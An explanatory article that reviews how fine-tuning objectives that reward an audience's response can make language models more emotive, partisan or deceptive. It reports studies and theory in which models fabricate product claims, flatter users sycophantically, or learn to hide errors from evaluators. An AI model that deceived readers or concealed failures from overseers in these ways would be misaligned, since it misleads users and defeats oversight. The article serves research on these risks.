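# Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and Other Fine-Tuning Objectives as Sources of Harmful Persuasive Content

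## The fine-tuning objectives and the content they are compared on

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes by repeatedly choosing a likely one. It first learns to make these predictions from an enormous body of writing, in a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning is any further training after that, on far less data, to make the model better at a particular job, such as answering questions politely, summarising court rulings or selling headphones. The fine-tuning objective is the quantity that this further training tries to raise or lower.

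Some fine-tuning objectives train the model to copy good examples. Others reward it for its text's effect on a reader, such as approval, a purchase, a vote, a click or a change of mind. Text that has these effects is often true and fair, but not always, and a score that measures only the effect cannot distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion. If training on such a score makes a model more emotive, partisan or deceptive, the cause could be the training algorithm, the effect being rewarded, or how strongly the training optimizes for that reward. A single experiment can easily change all three at once.

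Each fine-tuned model is compared with its baseline, the same model just before the fine-tuning under study. The baseline is usually a finished assistant that its developer has already fine-tuned on example answers and human approval, so it has habits from that training and "untrained" is a poor description of it.

### One phone case, five objectives

Suppose a shop wants a model that writes one-paragraph pitches for phone cases. The listing for one case mentions the phone it fits, a raised edge around the camera and a choice of four colours, but not the material. In the formulas below, x is the listing, y is a pitch, p(y | x) is the probability the model in training assigns to that pitch, and p₀(y | x) is the probability the baseline assigned to it.

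**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** needs prompts paired with texts worth copying, in this case listings paired with pitches that a good copywriter wrote for them. Training minimizes a loss, which *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) gives as −log p(y | x), averaged over the pairs. The loss falls as the copywriter's pitch becomes more probable, and it doesn't depend on sales figures. If the copywriter made up materials in the pitches, the model learns to do the same.

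**Rejection fine-tuning** needs only prompts and a human or automated judge to choose among the model's own outputs. The model writes two pitches for the case, shoppers pick one, and training discards the loser and treats the winner as if a copywriter had supplied it. The loss is −log p(y_win | x). El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models this way on the choices of twenty simulated shoppers (language models prompted to role-play customers), and did the same with simulated voters and social media users. They also tried a variant called text feedback, which adds −log p(t | x, y₁, y₂) to the loss, summed over the shoppers' written reasons t, so that the model also learns to predict why the shoppers liked a pitch.

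**Preference optimisation** keeps the loser. Its data are pairs of a better and a worse output for the same prompt, which is also what OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide asks developers to supply. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known version, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log p(y_win | x)/p₀(y_win | x) − log p(y_lose | x)/p₀(y_lose | x) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how tightly the baseline holds the model back. The bracket measures how much more the model has raised the winner than the loser, relative to where the baseline had them. A relative, IPO, takes the same pairs but aims the bracket at a fixed target, with the loss (bracket − 1/(2β))², so that widening the gap beyond the target brings no further gain. If shoppers preferred a pitch with an invented material to a plain one, both versions push the invention up and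 the plain pitch down.

**Reinforcement fine-tuning** needs prompts and a scoring rule but no example texts. The model writes pitches, the rule gives each a reward r(x, y), and an update makes high-scoring pitches more likely. Training maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β · KL(p ‖ p₀), and the loss is that quantity with its sign reversed. The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities, p, have drifted from those of a reference model, p₀, which is usually the baseline. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the objective in this form. A large β keeps the model close to the reference model, while setting β to zero leaves the reward as the only term in the objective.

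Many current pipelines use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), according to *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (2026). GRPO compares each output with the others generated for the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four pitches for the phone case, and the shares of shoppers who would buy are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. Subtracting the average from each share and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update makes the fourth pitch more likely and the first less likely. If all four had sold equally well, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that listing. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) treats this problem at length.

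**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** applies the same method to a learned reward. People compare outputs, and a reward model is trained on their comparisons to predict what people will prefer, usually with the loss −log σ( r(x, y_win) − r(x, y_lose) ). The language model is then trained to maximise the predicted approval minus the KL term. In the phone case, raters choose the pitch they think is better, and nobody has to buy anything. *RLSR* (2025) states that RLHF and reinforcement fine-tuning share one objective and differ only in the definition of the reward. An experiment can therefore support the claim that rewarding sales made the model deceptive without supporting the claim that reinforcement learning did.

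OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide recommends the method for tasks on which qualified experts, working independently, would agree about the answer. Persuasion does not fit that description, because a sales pitch has no correct answer and is judged by whether the audience buys. Researchers have nevertheless used the method to train open models to persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a model play prosecutor before a simulated juror. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction over three rounds, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service have been unable to start since 7 May 2026. According to a company notice quoted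 by a user in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, new training jobs will end on 6 January 2027.

### Two methods called RFT

RFT can stand for either rejection fine-tuning or reinforcement fine-tuning, and confusing the two leads to misreading the evidence. El and Zou use it for rejection fine-tuning, as do *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). OpenAI uses it for reinforcement fine-tuning, as do Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* and *Vanishing Gradients* (2023).

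Rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning are closely related, which makes them easier to confuse. If a pitch gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the first update of plain reinforcement learning points, on average, in the same direction as the first update of rejection fine-tuning. After that, rejection fine-tuning usually keeps learning from texts that the starting model wrote, whereas reinforcement fine-tuning has the updated model write new pitches, scores them, and updates it again, so the model can move much further from the baseline. El and Zou made a single pass over their winning texts and list DPO and GRPO among the methods still to try.

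Their study is thus evidence about what happens when an audience's choice selects the training data, under fairly light pressure. The loss is ordinary SFT, so it is a mistake to cite the "RFT" rows of their results as findings about reinforcement learning. The rows may still be relevant to someone who cares about the effects of rewarding a model for being chosen by an audience.

### Emotive, partisan and deceptive content

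Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, classify persuasion by its means. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence, while manipulation covertly exploits weak points in how a person decides. Deception is manipulation that induces a false belief. They add that there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation, citing the selective use of facts as an example. A pitch for a phone case can be selective in this way without saying anything false if it praises the raised edge but omits that the case blocks wireless charging.

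The three kinds of content are features of text, so they are easier to count than manipulation. Of the three, only deception is by definition a fault.

*Emotive* content tries to make the reader feel something, such as fear, guilt, pride or tenderness. "You know the half second before a dropped phone hits the pavement" is emotive, and for most phone owners it is also accurate. Sincere emotion is the borderline case. If an appeal after a real flood leaves readers grieving, their grief fits the facts. But a pitch which suggests that parents who don't buy a phone case are gambling with their child's only lifeline uses fear to persuade where the facts cannot. A judge that only counts emotional words will score the flood appeal and the phone case pitch alike.

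*Partisan* content takes a side between political camps. The hard case is honest partisanship, in which a candidate says what she sincerely believes and why the other party is wrong. A campaign speech can hardly avoid being partisan, but it can become more so. In one of El and Zou's examples, the baseline's speech called the candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", and after training the speech denounced "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The second speech is clearly more partisan, but whether it is less honest depends on the candidate's actual views.

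El and Zou classify that example as populism, rhetoric that sets the people against a corrupt elite or a dangerous enemy, and they count populism as misalignment, which is open to dispute. They grant that populism can reflect genuine public sentiment, but argue that it often oversimplifies, erodes trust in institutions without factual basis, and divides society into "us" and "them". That defence does not cover all populist rhetoric, and their judge looks for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken" without checking whether the claims are true. One of the biographies in their data belongs to a former prosecutor who sent a state senator to prison for corruption and who promises to challenge how Washington works. The judge would probably flag even a faithful speech for him. It flagged roughly a quarter of the speeches before any training on voters' choices (27% for one model,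 23% for the other), which suggests that much of this language is common to the genre. A rise in populist phrasing does show that training moved the style towards what the audience chose, but calling the rise harmful requires a further argument or a check of the claims against the record.

*Deceptive* content leads the reader to believe something false. Lying, as usually defined for people, also requires the speaker to disbelieve the statement and intend to mislead, and researchers disagree on whether a language model has beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen set this question aside and use "deception" broadly, to include accidental falsehoods. They reserve "strategic deception" for a system that can produce the truth but selectively produces falsehoods when rewards or instructions favour them. This definition is useful here because an experimenter can test it without looking inside the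 model, by changing the reward and checking whether the falsehoods change.

In practice, most studies measure something narrower, fabrication, which means a factual claim with no support in the material the model received. If the pitch describes our phone case as shatterproof polycarbonate, that is a fabrication, even if the case turns out to be polycarbonate. Puffery, the vague praise common in advertising, is a borderline case. El and Zou give the example of a case for a Garmin watch whose listing did not mention silicone. The baseline model's pitch made no claim about material, the model after rejection fine-tuning wrote of "high-quality materials", and the model after text feedback described soft, flexible silicone. The silicone claim is a fabrication, but "high-quality materials" is harder to classify because nobody can check the phrase and most shoppers discount it, yet it may still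 raise expectations a little. El and Zou call it a grey area, which seems right. A study that counts puffery as deception will report higher deception rates, both before and after training, than one that does not.

### What a fair comparison needs

The starting model has to be the same in every arm of the comparison. In El and Zou's social media task, the judge flagged 1.7% of one baseline's posts for disinformation and 7.8% of the other's, so a difference between trained versions of the two would mostly reflect that gap. The prompts have to match too, since an instruction to stay faithful to the listing, or to sell by any means, can alter the content by itself.

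Separating the three possible causes takes more than one training condition. To isolate the algorithm, an experimenter would keep the shoppers' choices as the signal and compare rejection fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. To isolate the reward, she would keep GRPO and replace sales with another reward, such as a score for accuracy. Optimisation pressure should be measured separately, for example by the KL distance from the baseline or the amount of reward gained, because an algorithm that looks more harmful may only have been running for longer. A valuable control is to train on pitches picked at random from the model's own output. Any change in that condition comes from the training procedure rather than from shoppers' preferences.

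Testing should use items that the model did not train on. El and Zou drew 1,024 products for training and a separate 1,024 for evaluation. Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 historical criminal trials and held back 100 for testing.

When a study produces thousands of texts, another language model, the judge, usually counts the harmful ones. The count depends as much on the judge's criterion as on how accurately the judge applies it. El and Zou's disinformation judge checks whether a text introduces numbers that were not in the prompt, so it will flag a correct population figure that the model reproduced from its training data and pass an invented endorsement from a doctor. People also need to check the judge's labels. El and Zou did this on twenty examples for each of their five judges. Agreement was around 0.9 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, for all but the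 judge of unsafe encouragement, which missed four of the ten cases that humans identified. Twenty examples is a small sample, and a judge that makes no mistake on ten harmless texts could still, at the usual 95% confidence, be wrong about as many as a quarter of harmless texts in general. In Wei and colleagues' study, the same model served as both juror and judge, so it may miss the same fabrication in both roles.

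Results should include both absolute and relative changes. For one of El and Zou's models, text feedback raised disinformation in social media posts by 189% and populism in speeches by 12%, but the absolute increases were nearly identical, at about 3.1 percentage points (from 1.7% to 4.8%) and 3.2 points (from 26.7% to 29.9%). The relative figure shows how sharply training changed a behaviour, and the absolute figure shows how many more readers would encounter it. Relative figures for rare behaviours are also unstable. When El and Zou's judge repeatedly assessed the same model's baseline sales pitches, one pass flagged 0.68% (seven pitches) and another flagged 0.98% (ten).

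That variation comes from the judging. Training adds its own noise, because chance decides which outputs the model samples and in what order it sees them. The only way to measure this noise is to repeat the training from several random starting points, or seeds. El and Zou averaged over three runs of the judge but report no repeated training runs, so their error bars cover only the noise in the judging.

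### Propensity and efficacy

Propensity is how often a model uses harmful tactics, and efficacy is how far its messages change what people believe or do. A model can be high in one and low in the other. The fullest attempt to measure both is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

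The study tested one released model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health. Participants first rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked for at least five exchanges with the model, which was given a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. One version of the model's instructions told it to use specific manipulative tactics. The other version set the same kind of goal without asking for those tactics, and told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and faced choices that appeared to have real consequences, such as signing a petition or donating part of their bonus.

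To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a judge search the model's replies for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about the person's surroundings, sowing doubt about their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They checked the judge against 5,401 human annotations on 499 replies. Those replies were all about public policy, so the researchers counted cues only in that domain. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. Even in the second case, the model was told to pursue a covert aim, so an assistant without such instructions might well have a lower rate.

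In those same policy conversations, the extra cues produced no detectable increase in influence. Both versions of the model influenced participants more than the cards did on three of the four measures, and the difference between the versions was not significant. In finance, however, explicit manipulation strengthened more people's existing beliefs, and in health it reversed more of them, while the health conversations without it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, and maligning an out-group was associated with more. These are correlations, not corrected for the number of tests, and the model may have used guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting.

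The study compares prompts on a single model and does not test any fine-tuning objective, but two of its details matter for studies that do. First, its measure of efficacy counts every change of mind, including those produced by good arguments, so a more persuasive model is not necessarily more harmful. Second, the rate of manipulative cues rose in both versions when Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with synthetic ones. Simulated audiences, which most of the training experiments rely on, may draw out more manipulation than people would. Rewarding a model for a sale, a vote or a shifted belief rewards efficacy, and whether propensity also rises depends on which texts the scoring audience prefers.

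## Theory: why rewarding an audience's response changes what a model says

Every fine-tuning objective has an optimum, the mix of outputs that would score best with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit anything. Real training stops short of this optimum but moves the model's outputs toward it.

### Where each objective leads

For **SFT**, let q be the distribution of the example texts. The average loss equals a constant plus KL(q ‖ p), so it is lowest when p = q. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes ordinary supervised training as reducing a divergence from the training set. A model trained on honest pitches therefore moves towards honest pitches, and one trained on a set in which 5% of pitches invent a material moves towards inventing one in 5% of its own. However, training may only weakly reduce a behaviour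 the model already has. If a model matches its honest examples perfectly except that it keeps 5% of its probability for deceptive pitches, its loss is higher by only −log 0.95, or about 0.05 per pitch, which is small compared with the loss on a whole paragraph.

For **reinforcement fine-tuning** with a penalty for leaving the baseline, the optimum is

p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. (The prompt x is left out to keep the formulas short.) The proof takes one substitution. For any p, the average reward minus β · KL(p ‖ p₀) equals β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is p = p*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the baseline as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show what happens without the penalty: the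 optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring outputs, even when the reward captures people's preferences perfectly.

Z cancels in the ratio of any two messages' probabilities, so training multiplies the odds of one against the other by exp(difference in reward / β). Halving β squares that multiplier.

**DPO** has the same optimum in principle. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved the formula above for the reward, giving r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. They then assumed that people choose between two outputs with probability σ(difference in reward), the Bradley–Terry model. Z cancels again, and the DPO loss follows. In practice, DPO differs from reinforcement fine-tuning in that it learns from a fixed set of pairs. If no pitch in the set contains an invented material, no comparison can directly reward inventing one. Reinforcement fine-tuning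 keeps scoring new outputs, so a tactic that becomes more common early in training gets more chances to earn reward later.

**Rejection fine-tuning** samples n outputs and trains the model on the one the audience responds to best. An output can be chosen only if the model samples it, and the chance of sampling it at least once in n tries is at most n times its baseline probability. One round can therefore multiply an output's probability by at most n, whatever the audience prefers. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact best-of-n distribution, which implies the same cap, and proves that its KL distance from the baseline is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 0.19 for n = 2.

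In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved that a model retrained repeatedly on the outputs people pick from its latest batch converges on the highest-reward outputs that the starting model could produce. Mixing reference data into every round limits the drift. When people pick from a very large batch, t rounds of retraining have the same optimum as penalised reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. Adding rounds therefore increases optimisation pressure, as lowering β does.

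The cap gives a rough check on real results. El and Zou trained for one round with n = 2, so selection alone should at most double the rate of any behaviour. Nine of the ten rates they report after rejection fine-tuning stay under the cap. The tenth is disinformation in one model's social media posts, which rose from 1.7% to 4.0%. The cap would be about 34 flagged posts out of 1,024, and the judge flagged about 41. Chance could explain the difference. If the excess is real, something other than the audience's preferences contributed, such as a general loss of care from narrow fine-tuning. Training on randomly picked outputs would help test this.

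### A worked example

The inputs here are invented and chosen for easy arithmetic. Let 5% of a baseline's messages be deceptive, and let a deceptive message beat an honest one 65% of the time. When two messages of the same kind meet, either may win. After one round of best-of-2, the deceptive share p becomes

p² + 2p(1 − p)(0.65) = 0.0025 + 0.0618 ≈ 6.4%.

The first term covers contests between two deceptive messages, and the second covers mixed contests that the deceptive message wins. If the model retrains on the winning messages and then writes the next batch, the formula applies again.

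| Rounds of best-of-2 | Deceptive share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 6.4% |
| 2 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 45.3% |
| 20 | 95.6% |

The effect of a single round would be hard to detect in a sample of a few hundred messages, but after ten rounds with the same audience and the same modest preference, deceptive messages become almost as common as honest ones.

Now suppose a reward model scores deceptive messages 0.2 higher than honest ones. The baseline odds of a deceptive message are 1 to 19. With β = 0.2, training multiplies these odds by e, about 2.7, and the deceptive share at the optimum is 12.5%. With β = 0.05, it multiplies them by e⁴, about 55, and the share is 74%. SFT on honest examples would push the share towards zero, and SFT on a random sample of the baseline's own messages would leave it near 5%.

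DPO on the first audience's choices can produce far more deception than one round of rejection fine-tuning, but the whole difference comes from optimisation pressure. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 65% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. With β = 0.2, DPO's optimum is then 54% deceptive, compared with 6.4% after one round of rejection fine-tuning with the same audience judging the same messages. With β at about 2.3, DPO's optimum is also 6.4%.

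### Three conditions for harm

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turned this arithmetic into a general result. Sycophancy is agreement with a user's mistaken belief, but their theorem holds for any behaviour that a judge could mark in a text. At the penalised optimum, the change in how often the behaviour appears equals its covariance with exp(r/β) among the baseline's outputs, divided by Z. When pressure is light, the change is approximately

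p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it) / β.

This expression contains all three conditions for harm. The reward must correlate with a harmful tactic, the baseline must sometimes use that tactic, and the pressure must be strong enough for the effect to matter. If any of the three is close to zero, the change will also be close to zero.

How often the tuned model uses a tactic depends heavily on how often the baseline used it. A tactic that appears in one baseline message in a million would, with the 0.2 reward gap and β = 0.05, still appear in only about 55 in a million. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that reinforcement learning will find new shortcuts to persuasion that people would struggle even to understand. In the formula, a new shortcut is a message that the baseline almost never writes and the audience rewards very highly. Such a message can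 dominate at the optimum if the penalty is weak. In actual training, the model also has to sample the message, or reach it through intermediate steps that are themselves rewarded.

Light pressure can reduce deception even when heavy pressure increases it. Suppose every honest message earns 0.2, while nine in ten deceptive messages earn 0 and the tenth earns 1, so deception earns less on average. Under light pressure (β = 1), the deceptive share falls slightly, from 5% to 4.8%. Under heavy pressure (β = 0.2), it rises to 23%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few deceptive messages that earn 1. These figures are invented too, but Shapira and colleagues point out that such a reversal can happen. A short pilot run that finds no harm is therefore weak evidence that a long run will cause none.

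They also tested the predicted direction of the change. For each of many questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of N replies increased sycophancy on those prompts as N grew, and reduced it on prompts where the corrections scored higher. This supports the view that selection amplifies whatever the reward model already scores higher, though the test selected among finished replies and did not retrain a model.

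### The argument that such a reward is indifferent to truth

Nothing so far requires the audience to like lies. A well-known worry is that an audience's response is the wrong kind of quantity to reward, because it does not depend on whether what the model says is true. The argument has the following steps.

1. Training makes an output more likely when its reward is higher.
2. The reward depends only on how the audience responds.
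3. The audience responds to what it can observe, so a true message and a false one that look alike to it earn the same reward.
4. Some false messages get a better response than the true ones the model would otherwise write.
5. Training therefore makes those false messages more likely.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to RLHF. DeVilling borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the liar, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, and the bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. He claims that raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, and that the trained model therefore produces confident assertions whether or not it has grounds for them. His argument is conceptual, illustrated with a few transcripts, and he ran no experiments.

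The first two premises describe a training design and hold for reinforcement fine-tuning on sales or votes, though a developer can make the second false by adding an accuracy term to the reward. The fourth is an empirical claim, and whether it is true depends on the audience. Wei and colleagues found that fabrication was associated with larger shifts in a simulated juror's belief, but so were logical appeals.

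The third premise is true, but DeVilling overstates it by describing RLHF as "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". If that were so, reward models would have no general tendency to prefer corrections to agreement with an error, but in Shapira and colleagues' test, agreement was favoured on only a minority of prompts. Raters recognise many falsehoods and mark them down. A more defensible conclusion is that the reward favours truth only to the extent that the audience recognises it.

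*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this for evaluators who want good outcomes but see only part of what happened. Standard RLHF then maximises how good the outcome looks, given what the evaluator believes about the unseen part. The paper's theorem compares a policy (a rule for what the system does) that looks best but is not with a truly best policy that does not look best. Relative to the truly best policy, the one that looks best must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better to the evaluator, and the evaluator overestimates it more. A pitch that hides the phone case's failure to charge wirelessly would be an example. In overjustification, the policy makes the evaluator underestimate it less but produces a worse result. An assistant that spends its time documenting its work instead of doing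 it would be an example. The theorem assumes that each state of the world produces a definite observation, and the paper extends it to DPO.

In their simplest example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. A clean log could mean that the assistant never tried the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator considers the second explanation unlikely enough, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors. Once the evaluator's suspicion passes a threshold, RLHF no longer rewards hiding them. In a small simulation, the behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted. What a model learns to say therefore depends on what the audience believes about it, as well as on what the audience can see.

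### Audiences that know the speaker's incentives

Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and true value disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly, though they call this case unrealistic. Even then, the evaluator does not always learn the truth when the system is rewarded for the evaluator's decision, as economists showed for a speaker who cannot lie.

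*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run, but the judge knows how it works and the prosecutor must report the result truthfully. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to the conviction of 30% of defendants. The prosecutor instead chooses one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of all defendants, and the judge convicts them all because each is 50% likely to be guilty. Half of those convicted are innocent, even though the prosecutor did not lie and the judge reasoned correctly.

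The judge's average belief is still 30%, because it is 50% for six defendants in ten and zero for the other four. A fully informed Bayesian's beliefs always average to the original belief. With such an audience, a prosecutor rewarded for average belief would gain nothing from selective evidence. Rewarding convictions, sales or votes would still favour it, because these decisions depend on belief passing a threshold. Wei and colleagues, who describe their courtroom game as roughly inspired by this theory, rewarded belief change. Their simulated juror became steadily easier to move during training, so it cannot have been discounting the prosecutor's arguments as a fully informed Bayesian would.

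Disclosure theory gives a more hopeful result. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) show that sellers who care only about sales end up revealing everything if they may stay silent but cannot make false claims. Suppose phone cases survive drops of one, two, three or four metres, in equal numbers. If every seller is silent, buyers assume the average, 2.5 metres, so sellers of the three- and four-metre cases do better by disclosing. Buyers then assume 1.5 metres for the cases still undisclosed, so the two-metre seller discloses too, and buyers can infer that any seller who remains silent has the one-metre case.

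The conclusion of the indifference argument is false here, even though its second premise is fully true. But this result requires that buyers can check claims without effort or expense, know that the seller has the information, and treat silence as bad news. El and Zou's shoppers were in a much weaker position. In the formal set-up, they choose based on a persona and the two pitches, without the product listing, so they cannot detect an invented claim about a product's material.

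### Audiences that catch some lies, punish them later or hear an opponent

Partial checking weakens selection for deception, but reverses it only if shoppers catch deception often enough. In the worked example, if a shopper always rejects a deception she catches, the deceptive message wins 0.65 × (1 − c) of its contests with honest ones, where c is the chance of being caught. Once c exceeds about 23%, the deceptive message wins less than half of these contests, and selection starts to reduce deception.

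That calculation treats all deceptions as equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that four-fifths of the deceptive messages contain lies that shoppers always catch, such as the wrong phone model, and one-fifth contain lies that they never catch, such as an untested claim about durability. The first round of best-of-2 cuts the deceptive share from 5% to 1.5%. But the lies that shoppers never catch still win 65% of their contests with honest messages, so by the seventh round the deceptive share is above 6%, and practically all of it comes from these lies. A judge that misses the same lies as the shoppers would report practically no deception.

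A penalty imposed after a deceptive sale discourages a model from deceiving only if it is included in the reward. If a quarter of deceived customers return their phone cases and the shop subtracts 0.8 for each return, the average penalty is 0.2 per deceived customer, which cancels the 0.2 advantage of deception. A training run that scores only the sale leaves this penalty out. Jones and Bergen observe that language models do not face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that deter people from deceiving. Hindsight feedback, which collects ratings after the consequences of a response are known or simulated, is one attempt to make the reward reflect them.

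An opponent can check claims for an audience that lacks the time or skill to do so. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that competition between informed parties can protect even an unsophisticated decision maker, provided the parties' interests conflict in the right way and they can prove what they report. Debate training applies this idea by having a second model argue against the first. Competition alone is not enough, though. El and Zou's two pitches compete for the same shopper, but neither includes a rebuttal of the other, so an invented feature goes unchallenged and may help its pitch win.

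These protections all work by exposing falsehoods, so they do little about emotive or partisan content that contains none. A rival candidate can disprove an invented crime figure, but not a speech that calls the system broken. If angry voters reward such speeches, training will make the rival's own model more likely to produce them too.

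## Training on simulated customers, voters and social media users

In theory, one round of choosing the better of two outputs should shift a model's writing only slightly, toward whatever the audience prefers. El and Zou ran that experiment in three simulated markets and concluded that competing for an audience makes models less honest. They named the effect "Moloch's Bargain", after an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on competitions that leave everyone worse off. The study appeared in October 2025, and a later revision added a test on people and a discussion of the uneven results. In the study's data, models became more populist after training on voters' choices. The evidence that they became more dishonest is much weaker and comes mainly from one model's social media posts.

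### How the three markets worked

Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated the text. They wrote sales pitches from Amazon listings of electronics, one-paragraph campaign speeches from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about CNN and Daily Mail articles. The models were instructed to make the text both appealing and accurate. For social media, they were told to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

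The model wrote two texts for each training item. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played twenty characters in turn, wrote down each character's thoughts about the texts, and chose one to buy from, vote for or like. A sale in this experiment is therefore a choice GPT-4o mini made while playing a character. The text that most characters chose went into the training set, together with the reasoning the model had written before it. El and Zou took the characters from a dataset of dialogue personas. The two examples they print are film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered Shakespearean actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

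Training was light and used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. For rejection fine-tuning, 1,024 winning texts in batches of 16 amount to 64 updates, and a run took an hour or two on one graphics processor. Text feedback also trained the model on the twenty characters' written thoughts. Each character's thoughts have the same weight in the loss as the winning text, so much of this training teaches the model to predict an audience's reactions rather than to write pitches.

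In the test, each trained model competed with its own baseline on new items before the same simulated audience. The table shows the trained model's share of the audience's choices, in percentage points above the 50% that would mean a tie.

| Model and method | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.1 | +2.4 | +5.4 |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.5 | +3.0 | +7.5 |
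| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.3 | +4.2 | +2.8 |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.9 | +4.9 | +2.4 |

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then judged the texts for five kinds of harm. Each entry in the next table gives the percentage of texts that GPT-4o flagged, followed in brackets by the change from the baseline in percentage points and in relative terms.

| Harm | Model | Baseline | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
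|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+0.52; +57.1%) | 1.27 (+0.36; +39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+0.13; +5.7%) | 2.60 (+0.32; +14.0%) |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+3.32; +12.5%) | 29.87 (+3.18; +11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+1.43; +6.2%) | 24.97 (+1.95; +8.5%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+1.27; +22.3%) | 7.23 (+1.53; +26.8%) |
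| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+1.33; +26.2%) | 6.41 (+1.33; +26.2%) |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+0.09; +5.6%) | 1.86 (+0.26; +16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+0.26; +26.5%) | 1.37 (+0.39; +39.8%) |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+2.31; +139.2%) | 4.79 (+3.13; +188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−1.14; −14.7%) | 5.53 (−2.25; −28.9%) |

Eighteen of the twenty changes are increases. Llama's social media disinformation is the exception, and it fell under both methods.

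### More numbers, more wrong numbers

The invented silicone in the Garmin pitch and the "radical progressive left" in the campaign speech are examples from the first two markets. The social media example concerns a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The source article reported at least 78 dead and 180 injured. The baseline's post mentioned many injuries but gave no figures. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning gave the article's figures, while the one trained with text feedback gave the death toll as 80.

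El and Zou call the last post disinformation because the figure of 80 does not appear in the article. The error is small, since "at least 78" does not rule out 80, but they reasonably note that readers rely on exact casualty figures in a crisis.

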